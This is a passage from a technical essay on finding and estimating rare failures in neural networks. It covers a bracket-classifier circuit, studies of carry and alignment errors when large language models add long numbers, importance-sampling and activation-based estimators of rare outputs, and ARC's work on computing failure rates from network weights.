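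The circuit suggests which strings should be hard. If an ending of m brackets has one opening bracket too many, then

p = 1/2 + 1/(2m)

The longer the ending, the closer p is to one half. The string `)(` followed by 18 copies of `()` contains equal numbers of both brackets, and only one of its endings breaks the rule. That ending has 37 brackets, so the network has to distinguish a p of 0.514 from 0.5. If the misplaced pair `)(` came at the end instead, p would be 1. The first head also gives some attention to brackets before its current position, which makes the difference even smaller.

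Redwood's researchers mentioned that a more accurate explanation might be used to predict such failures, but they concentrated on testing the explanation they had. The arena-in-12-weeks course goes further and lists adversarial examples for the bracket classifier as an optional exercise. A student can work out the circuit first and then use it to look for strings that the network misclassifies, which is the order that mechanistic prediction requires.

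Redwood's researchers tested their explanation by replacing the inputs to parts of the network with other strings that, according to the explanation, should have made no difference. The network was 91% accurate when they tested a simple version of the explanation this way, and 82% accurate when they tested a more detailed version. The test is severe because small mistakes in the explanation add up, but an explanation with gaps this large cannot identify the one random string in 10,000 that the network gets wrong.

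### What attention patterns can show

Attention patterns are often the first clue to a circuit, but they can mislead in networks that process brackets. A program that handles several types of bracket usually keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open, with the latest on top. If each closing bracket in a transformer attends to its matching opening bracket, the network seems to keep a stack too.

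Some researchers had reported such patterns, but later experiments with many kinds of bracket strings and network designs found that transformers with nearly perfect scores usually do not have them. In theory, a network can process brackets well even if it spreads its attention evenly, as the first head of Redwood's classifier roughly does. Examining single weights in isolation can mislead in the same way.

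A tester who misunderstood the network's algorithm would choose the wrong tests. For example, someone who believed that the network kept a stack, when in fact it compares proportions, would try deeply nested strings instead of long strings in which the proportion is just above one half.

Attention patterns can still be useful despite these findings. As arena-in-12-weeks explains, a pattern shows which positions a head reads from, but not what information it passes on. An analyst can work that out from other weights in the head and then check it with activation patching. Sharma, Dawes and Raval, in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, address the same problem by intervening on both activations and attention patterns to test whether a network uses the information that an analyst can read from its activations.

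The pattern in the one-layer adder is easier to interpret because information from a column can reach an answer digit only if a head attends to that column at that step. If no head gives the units column noticeable weight while the network computes the thousands digit, the network cannot use a carry that starts in the units column, whatever the heads write. This argument fails for networks with more layers, because an earlier layer may already have copied the information to another position.

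A tester can also search directly for inputs on which an explanation fails. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* did this for three published circuits, looking for the inputs on which each circuit's output differed most from the full network's. Two of the circuits behaved differently from the network even on ordinary inputs from the tasks they were supposed to explain, which were completing a sentence with the right person's name and continuing the documentation of a computer program.

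The rule for the one-layer adder is a few lines of code, so a tester could compare the rule's answers with the network's on a million random sums, or on all 10 billion. Exact addition would find the network's errors just as quickly, but the comparison with the rule would also show which errors the rule fails to predict and which predicted errors the network doesn't make.

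## Large language models adding long numbers

A large language model is a transformer trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next token, and it learns addition along with many other tasks. Researchers have studied how these models add by giving them random and specially built sums, checking whether their answers obey properties such as a + b = b + a, and changing their internal activations.

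### Random sums of up to 100 digits

In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) tested six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For each length from 1 to 100 digits, they drew 100 random pairs of numbers of that length and asked each model to write only the sum. All six models became much less accurate as the numbers got longer. Most made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits, so random testing finds failures easily here.

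Bie and colleagues then compared the wrong answers with the correct ones and found two common kinds of mistake:

- **Misalignment.** The model adds the numbers as if one of them had moved a few places sideways. The sum 555555 + 123456 is 679,011, but shifting the first number one place to the left gives 5,679,006. An answer counts as misaligned if its first six digits match such a shifted sum. A random wrong answer would match about 0.002% of the time.
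- **Close carry errors.** A close carry is a column whose total, including any incoming carry, is 9 or 10. The model either carries from a total of 9 or fails to carry from a total of 10, so the first wrong digit is off by one.

About 19% of the columns in a random sum are close carries, so if the first wrong digit were equally likely to be any of the nine wrong digits, about 2% of wrong answers would look like close carry errors by chance.

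| Model | Errors of these two kinds | Digits per token |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 |

Claude Opus 4.1 mostly made carry errors, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the numbers. Some models also produced runaway answers, which were at least 50% too long and sometimes had thousands of digits.

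### Why GPT-5 does better when the length is a multiple of three

GPT-5 was significantly more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three. Its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, groups digits in threes from the left and puts any remaining digits in a shorter token at the end. It splits 123456 into 123 and 456, and 1234567 into 123, 456 and 7. The token 456 stands for 456 in the first number and 4,560 in the second, and this shift probably makes the columns easier to confuse.

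Misalignment errors followed the same three-digit cycle in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1, which also group digits in threes, but not in the Google models, which use one token per digit. The most common shift was the length of a full token, which is three places for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 and one place for the Google models. But the models with single-digit tokens misaligned numbers more often overall, so longer tokens may help if they all have the same length.

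A tester who tried only 30, 60 and 90 digits would overestimate how well GPT-5 adds, because all three lengths are multiples of three. Multiples of three have no special role in addition, so this boundary between success and failure comes from the tokenizer.

Adding leading zeros is a simple way to check the explanation, although Bie and colleagues do not report trying it. Writing 1234567 as 001234567 gives the tokens 001, 234 and 567. If the short final token causes the errors, accuracy should improve. Bie and colleagues cite a related experiment by Singh and Strouse, in which separators that grouped the digits from the right made GPT-4 more accurate.

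### A rule that looks one column ahead

The weights of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini are not public, so outside researchers look for the mechanism in smaller, openly available models. *The Lookahead Limitation* (Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann) studies Mistral-7B, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3. These models write the leading digit first, so they must work out in advance whether a carry will reach it.

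Baeumel and colleagues propose that the models decide whether to carry by checking only the next column to the right. In 147 + 293, the tens digits sum to 13, so the hundreds digit needs a carry regardless of the units digits. In 147 + 255, the tens digits sum to 9, so the hundreds digit depends on whether the units produce a carry. The proposed rule ignores the units, so the model has to guess whether to add a carry to the hundreds digit.

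To test this, the researchers built five sets of 100 sums. The table shows how often each model got the hundreds digit right.

| Type of sum | Example | Mistral-7B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No carry | 231 + 124 | 100% | 98% | 100% |
| Carry from units to tens only | 236 + 125 | 100% | 96% | 99% |
| Carry from tens to hundreds | 252 + 163 | 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Tens sum to 9, carry from units | 246 + 155 | 77% | 68% | 94% |
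| Tens sum to 9, no carry | 256 + 142 | 71% | 75% | 80% |

All three models had trouble only when the tens digits summed to 9, as the rule predicts. However, their scores are too high for a model that ignores the units. Such a model would be equally likely to add a carry in either of the last two sets, so its two scores would add up to about 100%, whereas the actual totals range from 143% to 174%. Baeumel and colleagues suggest that Gemma-2-9B tends to add a carry when the carry is uncertain, but a model that did this regardless of the units would do badly on the last set, where Gemma-2-9B scored 80%. The models therefore seem to get some information from the units but use it unreliably.

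### Adding more than two numbers

The rule also predicts that adding more numbers will be harder. When a model adds k numbers, with k up to 10, the carry into a column can be anything from 0 to k − 1. With four numbers, a column whose digits sum to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9 may pass on an extra 1, depending on the columns to its right. Baeumel and colleagues assume that in these cases the model picks one of the two possible carries at random.

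They predict that the first digit will be right 97.4% of the time for two numbers and 87.8% for four. These figures treat every possible column sum as equally likely. If the digits themselves are random, the last digit of a column sum is equally likely to be any digit, so the expected accuracy is

1 − (k − 1)/20

The predicted accuracy is 95% for two numbers and 85% for four. Gemma-2-9B scored 98.8% on two numbers, above both predictions. With more numbers, the accuracy of the Mistral and Gemma models fell roughly as predicted, then dropped below the prediction for sums of about eight or more numbers.

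This decline is weaker evidence for the rule than it looks, because the prediction depends on how the model guesses. When the tens digits of four numbers sum to 7, the tens column carries an extra 1 into the hundreds only if the units column carries 3, which happens about 2% of the time. A model that looked one column ahead and always chose the more likely carry would get about 95% of the hundreds digits right, not 85%. Sorting the errors by column sum would show whether the models guess at random.

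### What the activations show

Baeumel and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that predict a particular value from a model's activations. While Mistral and Gemma 2 were computing the hundreds digit, probes predicted the answer's tens digit much more accurately than its units digit. Accuracy on the units digit stayed below 24%, compared with 10% for guessing.

The researchers took this as evidence that the models ignore the units. But the hundreds digit depends on whether the units produce a carry, which cannot be determined from the units digit of the answer. For example, 6 + 5 and 0 + 1 both end in 1, but only the first produces a carry. A probe trained to detect the carry would be a better test.

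An intervention gave stronger evidence for part of the rule. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identified groups of neurons in Gemma-2-9B that help produce particular digits of an answer, such as the tens digit. Baeumel and colleagues ran the model on sums such as 347 + 231 and replaced the activations of the group for the tens digit with those from 347 + 482, where the tens digits produce a carry. The probability of the original hundreds digit fell by 49.6 percentage points, and that of the next higher digit rose by 48.8.

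The intervention shows that the tens neurons help pass information to the hundreds digit. It did not involve carries that start further to the right, so it does not show that the model ignores them.

Llama 3 writes up to three digits in a single token, and Llama-3-8B got nearly every three-digit sum in the five sets right. The researchers also tested six-digit sums, where a carry may have to pass from one token to the next. Llama-3-70B got the thousands digit right in 79% of sums without carries and 67% of those with a carry from the hundreds column. When the carry started in the tens column and passed through the hundreds, accuracy fell to 48%. Tests should therefore include sums in which a carry passes through several columns and crosses a token boundary.

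In *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?*, Peixu, Yu and colleagues (2025) found several attention heads that handle carries of different lengths, so the mechanism may extend beyond one column. By intervening on Mistral-7B, they raised its accuracy on 20-digit sums from 2% to 38%. The one-column rule with random guesses would get a little over a third of random 20-digit sums right, so if the test sums were random, that rule alone can't explain an accuracy as low as the original 2%.

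According to *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026), Nikankin and colleagues found that models add with a "bag of heuristics", many partial rules spread across different sets of neurons, rather than a single algorithm. Bie and colleagues point out that the Nikankin study mainly covered Llama models and answers that fit in one token, so it provides little evidence about 50-digit sums.

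### Carry errors as independent slips

Bie and colleagues describe close carry errors more simply, using the earlier formula for independent slips. If each of n close carries goes wrong with probability p, the model gets the sum right with probability (1 − p)^n. With p = 1% and n = 15, this is 0.99¹⁵ ≈ 0.86, so the model gets about one in seven such sums wrong. A sum with 15 close carries typically has about 75 digits.

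To test this description, Bie and colleagues selected sums with exactly 15 close carries and left out other kinds of error. They set p for each model to match its overall error rate, then counted how many close carries the model got right before its first mistake. The results often matched the formula closely, especially for Gemma 3 27B, but several models were less likely than predicted to fail at the last close carry.

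When p is small, the formula predicts that the first mistake is almost equally likely at any close carry. With p = 1%, about 7.1% of failures should begin at the first close carry and 6.2% at the fifteenth. The match therefore shows mainly that errors are not concentrated at particular points in the sum. Some types of close carry could still be harder than others.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue that errors within an answer are correlated, because the same small faults in attention affect every digit. In their model, these faults build up as the input gets longer, and the answer goes wrong once they exceed a threshold. Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and a number q that reflects how many different ways there are to go wrong. For q = 2, the accuracy on numbers of length c simplifies to

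1 − e^(−1/(rc²))

The table compares this formula, with r = 0.0001, to independent errors at a constant rate per digit. Both give 63% at 100 digits.

| Length | Accumulating errors | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| 50 digits | 98% | 80% |
| 100 digits | 63% | 63% |
| 200 digits | 22% | 40% |

If errors accumulate in this way, good results at 50 digits are a poor guide to accuracy at 100.

Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted the addition results of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, but did not fit those of Gemini 2.5 Pro at all. It did fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results once the prompt required a specific digit-by-digit method, so they suspect that the model otherwise uses different methods for numbers of different lengths. Their formula covers all errors, while Bie and colleagues' covers only close carry errors, so both could be partly right. Raju and Netrapalli's study used about 200,000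 prompts across eight tasks and cost about $11,000.

### A test to separate limited lookahead from independent slips

The following test is analysis, not a reported experiment. It uses pairs of sums that contain the same columns in a different order:

- 1664446 + 1555555 = 3220001
- 1464646 + 1555555 = 3020201

In both sums, three columns have digits that sum to 9 and receive a carry, so both sums have three close carries. These columns are next to each other in the first sum and separated in the second. A tester could build longer sums with 15 such columns and compare the two arrangements.

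| How the model handles carries | 15 in one run | 15 scattered |
|---|---|---|
| Independent slips, p = 1% | 86% | 86% |
| Looks one column ahead, guesses each time | 0.003% | 0.003% |
| Looks one column ahead, makes one guess per run | 50% | 0.003% |
| Looks a few columns ahead | 50% or less | nearly 100% |

The third row is plausible because a model's later digits seem to stay consistent with its early guess. Baeumel and colleagues report that when a model got the first digit of 246 + 155 (which is 401) wrong, it tended to answer 391, not 301. It left out the carry into the hundreds and also wrote the tens digit as if there were no carry from the units.

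About 100 sums of each kind would be enough to tell 86% from 50%. Random sums are much less useful. About 450 of Bie and colleagues' 10,000 sums should have exactly 15 close carries, and only about three of those would contain four neighbouring columns that each sum to 9.

Their existing data could still help to show what causes the errors. In about 53% of close carries, the two digits sum to 9, so the outcome depends on columns further to the right. In the rest, the digits sum to 8 or 10, and those columns don't affect the outcome. If looking only one column ahead causes the errors, nearly all of them should occur in the first group. If the errors are independent and equally likely at every close carry, both groups should have the same error rate.

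### Swapped numbers and unfamiliar symbols

In *Do Large Language Models Truly Grasp Addition?* (2025), Yan, Lu and colleagues tested 12 models on properties that any correct method of addition should satisfy. They used 100,000 sums of numbers with up to 20 digits and included each sum in both orders.

For three models with 7 or 8 billion weights, swapping the two numbers turned a right answer into a wrong one in about 20% of 50,000 pairs. In this test, the models always chose the most likely next token. When the choice was partly random, the rate ranged from 1.6% to 10.8% across seven models, including larger ones.

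These violations don't necessarily mean that the models systematically treat the two orders differently. The least accurate model in the study got about 74% of ordinary sums right. If its errors on the two orders were unrelated, it would get the first order right and the second wrong in about 19% of pairs (0.74 × 0.26).

Swapping the numbers is still a useful metamorphic test for misalignment. In every model Bie and colleagues tested except GPT-5, misalignment errors were nearly always equivalent to shifting the first number to the left. Such a model might answer 5,679,006 for 555555 + 123456 and 1,790,115 for 123456 + 555555, and the mismatch would reveal the error.

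A carry error that depends only on the column sums would recur after the swap, as it does in the invented six-digit adder, but an independent slip would usually not recur in the same place. Checking whether the same wrong digit appears again after a swap could therefore also help separate fixed rules from random slips.

Yan and colleagues also replaced the ten digits with unfamiliar symbols, and the accuracy of Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from 99.8% to 7.5%. They concluded that models rely on familiar patterns of digits rather than a general rule. The result suggests that the learned algorithm is tied to ordinary digits, but the task also requires the model to keep track of ten new symbols. A tester can't infer from failures on symbols which ordinary sums the model will get wrong.

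Their third property was that accuracy should not rise as the numbers get longer. Many models got worse at 4 to 6 digits and then improved at 8 to 10, which Yan and colleagues saw as another sign of memorized patterns. A tokenizer can also make longer sums easier, as GPT-5's three-digit cycle shows, but that cycle alone would not explain a rise at 8 and 10 digits.

### Consistency across similar questions

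*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, grouped into families of four closely related versions. The five best models answered 96–98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across a family.

Much of this drop would occur even if the models were not especially sensitive to changes in a question. If a model gets each of four answers right independently with probability 97%, it gets all four right with probability 0.97⁴, or 88.5%. The questions are also harder than randomly chosen easy ones, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had got it wrong in four tries.

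Only 12 of the 544 questions involve basic arithmetic, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual tasks, so the exam is better evidence about consistency in general than about addition.

Rewording an arithmetic word problem can also change whether a model solves it. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compared 21 models on different wordings of questions from GSM8K, a set of school-level problems. The median model failed at least one alternative wording of 18% of the problems it had solved in their original form. It also solved at least one alternative wording of 64% of the problems it had originally failed. A tester who tries only one wording can therefore miss failures or mistake an occasional error for a lack of ability.

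### Newer models and tools

*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (Ni, 2026) tested newer models on Number Cookbook, a set of basic tasks with whole numbers, decimals, fractions and scientific notation. The table compares exact answers on numbers of ordinary length and on longer numbers.

| Model | Ordinary length | Longer numbers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 76.6% | 40.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 82.2% | 50.0% |
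| Gemini 3, minimal reasoning | 92.5% | 63.4% |
| Gemini 3, high reasoning | 86.4% | 85.0% |

More reasoning greatly improved Gemini 3's score on longer numbers, but it used 21 times as many tokens and lowered the score on ordinary numbers. The scores cover comparison, conversion and other operations as well as addition, so they are not directly comparable with Bie and colleagues' results.

Nobody seems to have published a similar test of long addition for the latest models. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest consistency score on Humanity's First Exam, 92.4%. The exam has so few arithmetic questions that we can learn little from it about the model's addition.

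A model that can run code does not need to add long numbers itself. When Bie and colleagues let Gemini 2.5 Pro run code, it usually wrote a short Python program and was far more accurate. It still made errors when it did not use the program or copied the result incorrectly. Python's addition is exact even with long carry runs, so a tester should instead check whether the model ran the program and whether its final answer matches the output.

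## How much failure remains when no test fails

When a search finds no failing inputs, the tester may still need to know how often the network will fail in use. If a million random tests produce no failures, the 3/N bound puts the failure rate below about three in a million. A network that fails at that limit and answers a billion questions a day would get about 3,000 of them wrong.

One failing input proves that failures exist but doesn't show how common they are. A tester can sometimes estimate the failure rate even without having seen a failure.

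### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates the probability of a rare event by drawing the inputs that might cause it more often than usual and then correcting for the change. Let p(x) be the probability of input x under the generator of interest, and q(x) its probability under the generator that the tester actually uses. After drawing N inputs from the second generator, the tester estimates the failure rate as

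(1/N) × the sum of p(x)/q(x) over the inputs that fail

The weight p(x)/q(x) is small for inputs that the second generator draws too often. The estimate's average over many repetitions equals the true failure rate if the second generator can produce every failing input.

Take the invented six-digit adder, which leaves out carries that pass through four or more columns and fails on 0.009% of uniform sums. A tester who suspects long carries could make each column sum to 9 half of the time instead of a tenth of the time. Each column of 9 then has a weight of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2, and every other column has a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8. The weight of a whole sum is the product over its six columns. For 212345 + 187655, which has four columns of 9 and two others, it is

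0.2⁴ × 1.8² = 0.0052

The adder fails on one in 32 of these sums, and the failing sums have an average weight of 0.00288. Multiplying the two gives 0.00009, the correct failure rate. With 10,000 such sums, the tester would see about 312 failures, and the estimate would typically be off by about 7%. Ordinary random testing would need about 2.2 million sums to be as precise.

The flip-flop stress tests also drew rare inputs more often, but without these weights, so their error rates did not apply to ordinary strings.

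Importance sampling can give an estimate that looks precise but is too low if the tester is wrong about where the failures are. Suppose the adder had a second fault that affected one in 10,000 of the sums with no column of 9. Its true failure rate would then be 0.014%. Only 1.6% of the new generator's sums have no column of 9, so a test of 10,000 sums from this generator would have a 98% chance of missing the second fault, which would leave the estimate near 0.009%.

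### Rare outputs of small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares importance sampling with methods that extrapolate from a network's activations. Both estimate how often a model gives a particular token the highest score as the next token, an output that is rare but not necessarily wrong. Wu and Hilton tested the methods on transformers with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of random input, such as random English words or "He screamed:" followed by random capitals.

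Wu and Hilton ran each network on 2³² (about 4.3 billion) random inputs of each kind to find the true probabilities. They then picked up to 256 tokens per kind with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could use only about 2¹⁶ (65,536) runs of the network per token, so plain sampling would almost never have produced the token.

They tested four methods:

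- **Token-by-token importance sampling** uses gradients to find which input tokens tend to raise the target's score, and draws those tokens more often. It chooses each input token independently.
- **Random-walk importance sampling** changes one input token at a time and tends to keep changes that raise the target's score. It can therefore find combinations of tokens that matter only together.
- **Recombined activations** splits the network's final activations on each input into two parts. It treats the parts as independent and pairs every first part with every second part, which turns 65,536 real activations into 4.3 billion artificial ones. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target.
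- **Bell-curve extrapolation** measures how far the target's score usually falls short of the highest score, fits a bell curve to this gap, and calculates how often it would close.

To score an estimate, Wu and Hilton divided the true probability by it and applied the formula

r − ln r − 1

where r is the ratio. A perfect estimate scores 0, one that is ten times too high scores 1.4, and one that is ten times too low scores 6.7. The measure therefore treats underestimates as much worse. It is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted each method's estimates with a fitted formula that raised zeros to a small positive number.

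The table shows average scores, where lower is better. The first row uses the score of the best constant guess to represent plain sampling.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell-curve extrapolation | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activations | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
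| Random-walk importance sampling | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Both kinds of importance sampling beat both kinds of extrapolation. The random walk did better on the larger networks, probably because combinations of tokens matter more there. But even the best method was not very accurate. A score of 1.48 corresponds to an estimate about four times too low or eleven times too high.

Recombining activations improved with more samples but levelled off at a worse score than importance sampling, because the two parts are not really independent.

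Wu and Hilton still think extrapolation is worth developing, because importance sampling has to find inputs that produce the rare output. They give the example of a network that computes the SHA-256 hash of its input, a 256-bit code designed so that nobody can feasibly work backwards from it to an input. A search for an input with one particular code will fail, so importance sampling will estimate that code's probability as zero. Treating the codes as random immediately gives 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷, which is a good estimate.

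This form of extrapolation is harder to apply to arithmetic. A forbidden word is a failure whatever the input, but 300000 is right for some sums and wrong for others, so the method would have to model the correct answer together with the network's activations. Importance sampling only needs an oracle to check each answer.

### A different ranking of the same methods

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, object to the fitted adjustment. Fitting it requires the true probabilities, which a tester would not have. They propose a measure that stays finite when an estimate is zero. For a true probability p, the penalty is the integral from p to the estimate of

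(t − p)/(t + ε)^α

The small number ε limits the penalty for zero, and α sets how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate. With α = 1.5, the two count about equally. With α = 2 and ε = 0, the formula gives Wu and Hilton's measure.

They also introduce an estimation method that searches among activations instead of inputs. It starts with 2,000 activation vectors from ordinary inputs and measures how far the target's score is below the highest other score for each. It keeps the 40% with the smallest gaps and copies them until there are 2,000 again. It then changes the copies at random, without letting any gap exceed the largest gap it kept, and repeats the process until the target has the highest score. The estimated probability is the product of the shares that survived each round. For example, fifteen rounds at 40% give 0.4¹⁵, or about one in a million.

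The table shows the average losses on Wu and Hilton's networks with α = 1.5 and no fitted adjustment.

| Method | One layer | Two layers | Four layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random-walk importance sampling | 456 | 453 | 380 |
| Token-by-token importance sampling | 225 | 443 | 707 |
| Recombined activations | 67 | 54 | 47 |
| Search among activations | 17 | 51 | 28 |

Importance sampling drops from first place to last, mainly because it often finds no suitable input for the rarest tokens and so returns zero. Its result depends on ε, which sets the penalty for those zeros. Parulekar and Liu also improved the method that recombines activations by fixing a bug in its code.

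With α = 2, recombined activations beat the new search on all three networks. Their estimates tend to be too high, and this measure mostly penalizes estimates that are too low. A tester therefore has to decide which error is worse before choosing a method.

Some of the differences may be due to noise in the reference values. A token with a probability of one in a billion appears only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so its reference probability is uncertain by about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu left out the tokens with the fewest appearances, their method no longer consistently beat recombined activations at α = 1.5.

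The new search also takes a lot of computation. On the two-layer network, one estimate takes about 2.7 × 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations, 116 times as many as token-by-token importance sampling. That would be enough to run the network on about 7.6 million random inputs. The same random inputs can be used for all 256 tokens, but the search must be repeated for each token. The operations for 256 searches would be enough for about two billion random inputs, almost half as many as Wu and Hilton used to find the true probabilities.

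The search may also find activations that no real input produces. The method can therefore suggest that a failure is possible without giving the tester an example to check.

Other researchers estimate how often a language model produces a rare kind of text when it answers the same prompt repeatedly. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), importance sampling with 1,000 answers gave about the same estimates of harmful output as plain sampling with 10,000 for most prompts. Liu, Didier and colleagues instead shift sampling towards unfinished answers that seem likely to lead to the rare text, in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026).

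The ideal guide for such a search would be the probability that an unfinished answer leads to the event. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that, before the first token, this is the same probability the tester wants to estimate, so in practice the tester has to use a rougher guide.

### Calculating a failure rate from ten weights

For a small enough network, an analyst can calculate the failure rate from the weights. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organization, created *AlgZoo*, a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 weights, trained on simple tasks. The networks ARC has studied longest read a list of numbers one at a time and report the position of the second-largest.

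The smallest of these has ten weights and reads two numbers, x and then y, so it only has to find the smaller one. It gets about one pair in 13,000 wrong. It has two neurons, and the case where x is positive shows how they work. After a rescaling that doesn't affect the answers, the neurons' final values are

u = max(0, y − ax)

v = max(0, cx − y)

where a is at most 1 and c is at least 1. The network answers that y is smaller if Qv is greater than Pu, where P and Q are positive numbers that depend on the output weights.

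If y is below ax, only v is above zero, and the network correctly picks y. If y is above cx, only u is above zero, and it correctly picks x. Between these limits, both neurons are active, and the network picks y if

(Pa + Qc)x > (P + Q)y

This comparison is exact only if Pa + Qc equals P + Q. In the trained network, the two sums differ by about one part in 2,048 (2¹¹), so the network switches its answer at a line whose slope differs from 1 by about 1/2,048, instead of at the correct line, y = x. The same happens when x is negative, with two other weights in place of a and c.

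The wrong answers lie in the thin wedge between the two lines. Near a slope of 1, a small change in slope turns a line by half that amount in radians, so the wedge has an angle of 1/4,096. With one wedge for positive numbers and one for negative numbers, the total angle is 1/2,048. The inputs follow a bell curve that makes every direction in the plane equally likely, so the error rate is this angle divided by a full turn:

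1/(2π × 2,048) ≈ 1/12,900

This agrees closely with the measured rate. A random test would need about 39,000 pairs for a 95% chance of seeing one failure.

All the failures are pairs of nearly equal numbers, and the correct answer changes where the two numbers are equal. A boundary-value tester would look there without seeing the weights. Four tests should be enough: 1 and 1.0001, and −1 and −1.0001, each pair in both orders. If the mismatch is around one part in 2,048, the network should get one of the two orders wrong for each pair.

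These four tests would not reveal the failure rate, but the calculation gives both the rate and the location of the failures. It also shows how to repair the network. If a, c and the two corresponding weights for negative numbers are all 1, and P equals Q, the network's output is always correct.

### Larger networks on the same task

| Weights | Numbers in the list | Accuracy | Estimate from the weights |
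|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 99.99% | much more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | about as efficient as sampling |
| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | none that competes with sampling |

The analysis of the ten-weight network checks each combination of active neurons separately, which soon becomes impractical because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of steps. For the 32-weight network, ARC used approximate symmetries to avoid checking every combination. The researchers think they more or less understand this network, and they hand-built a version that is 99.99% accurate.

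ARC understands only part of the 432-weight network. One of its 16 neurons approximately stores the largest number so far, excluding the latest. Others each store the largest number after leaving out one particular position. These values are useful because, when the omitted position holds the largest number overall, the stored value is the second-largest. ARC used this method to build a 22-neuron network by hand that is 99% accurate.

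The analysis of the trained network covers only five neurons, and most of the other 11 are more densely connected. ARC has not matched most of the trained network's neurons to neurons in the hand-built one, or worked out how the small errors in its approximations add up. It has therefore set a public challenge to estimate this network's accuracy from its weights at least as efficiently as random sampling does. Because one estimate could be right by luck, ARC suggests adding noise to the weights and averaging the squared error over many altered versions of the network.

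In comments on the forum LessWrong, Keane reported that the network becomes 100% accurate when all but the two largest numbers are set to zero. Its errors must therefore come from interference by the other eight numbers, which a tester could vary while keeping the top two fixed. Keane also found that the calculation can be treated as linear once an analyst knows which neurons are active at each step. This explains much of the network's behaviour but does not yet give an estimate of its accuracy. Nobody seems to have published a solution that meets the challenge.

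Few methods estimate overall accuracy better than random sampling. A tester with an oracle can run the network on 10,000 lists and estimate its accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. An explanation of the network's algorithm would be more valuable for failures too rare to appear in such a test.

### A conjecture about matching random sampling

ARC suspects that a calculation from the weights can always do at least as well as random sampling, and calls this conjecture the matching sampling principle. According to the conjecture, every type of network has an estimation method that works for any setting of the weights if it receives a suitable explanation of that particular network. The explanation can be about as long as the list of weights. For any number of samples N, the method should

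- take no more time than running the network on N random inputs,
- have an average squared error no larger than that of N random samples, and
- deduce its estimate from the network's structure.

An explanation could just contain the answer, so the full version of the principle requires good estimates for many randomly chosen questions about the network. ARC has not proved the principle or formally defined what it means to deduce an estimate from structure.

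In *ARC progress update*, ARC's Eric illustrates the difference between sampling and deduction with a hypothetical network that gives the same output on 100 inputs. A tester who relies on sampling takes this as evidence about the untested inputs, while one who relies on deduction concludes nothing about them until they can explain the pattern.

Such an explanation can save a lot of sampling. If a disaster requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Seeing one case would take about 10¹⁸ sampled inputs, whereas estimating each condition separately takes about a million.

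The conjecture is limited to matching sampling because some networks have little structure to exploit. Suppose the average output depends on 1,024 effectively random computations, and there is time to do only half of them. An estimate that uses this structure is then only slightly better than sampling.

Even if a good explanation exists, a tester still has to find it. The explanation could be as hard for people to read as the network itself, so ARC hopes an algorithm can build it during training. No such algorithm is available for the networks in use today, which limits the principle in practice.

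### Estimates for untrained networks

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a network's average output on random inputs more efficiently than sampling does. Their networks are multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) with random weights. An MLP passes its input through a series of layers, each of which multiplies by a matrix of weights and applies a simple function to every result.

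Their method starts with the means and covariances of the inputs and calculates how each layer changes them, without running the network on any input. For more precision, it also tracks higher-order statistics that measure how far the activations depart from a bell curve.

For a network with n neurons per layer, random sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. The new method takes time proportional to n/ε², so its speed advantage grows with the width. The proof requires a fixed number of layers, large n, a small enough ε, and polynomial activation functions. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 neurons and a more common activation function, the method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the arithmetic.

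The advantage was greater for rare events. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* reports that the method sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) to within 30%, using about as much arithmetic as N random samples require. N random samples would usually include no such event.

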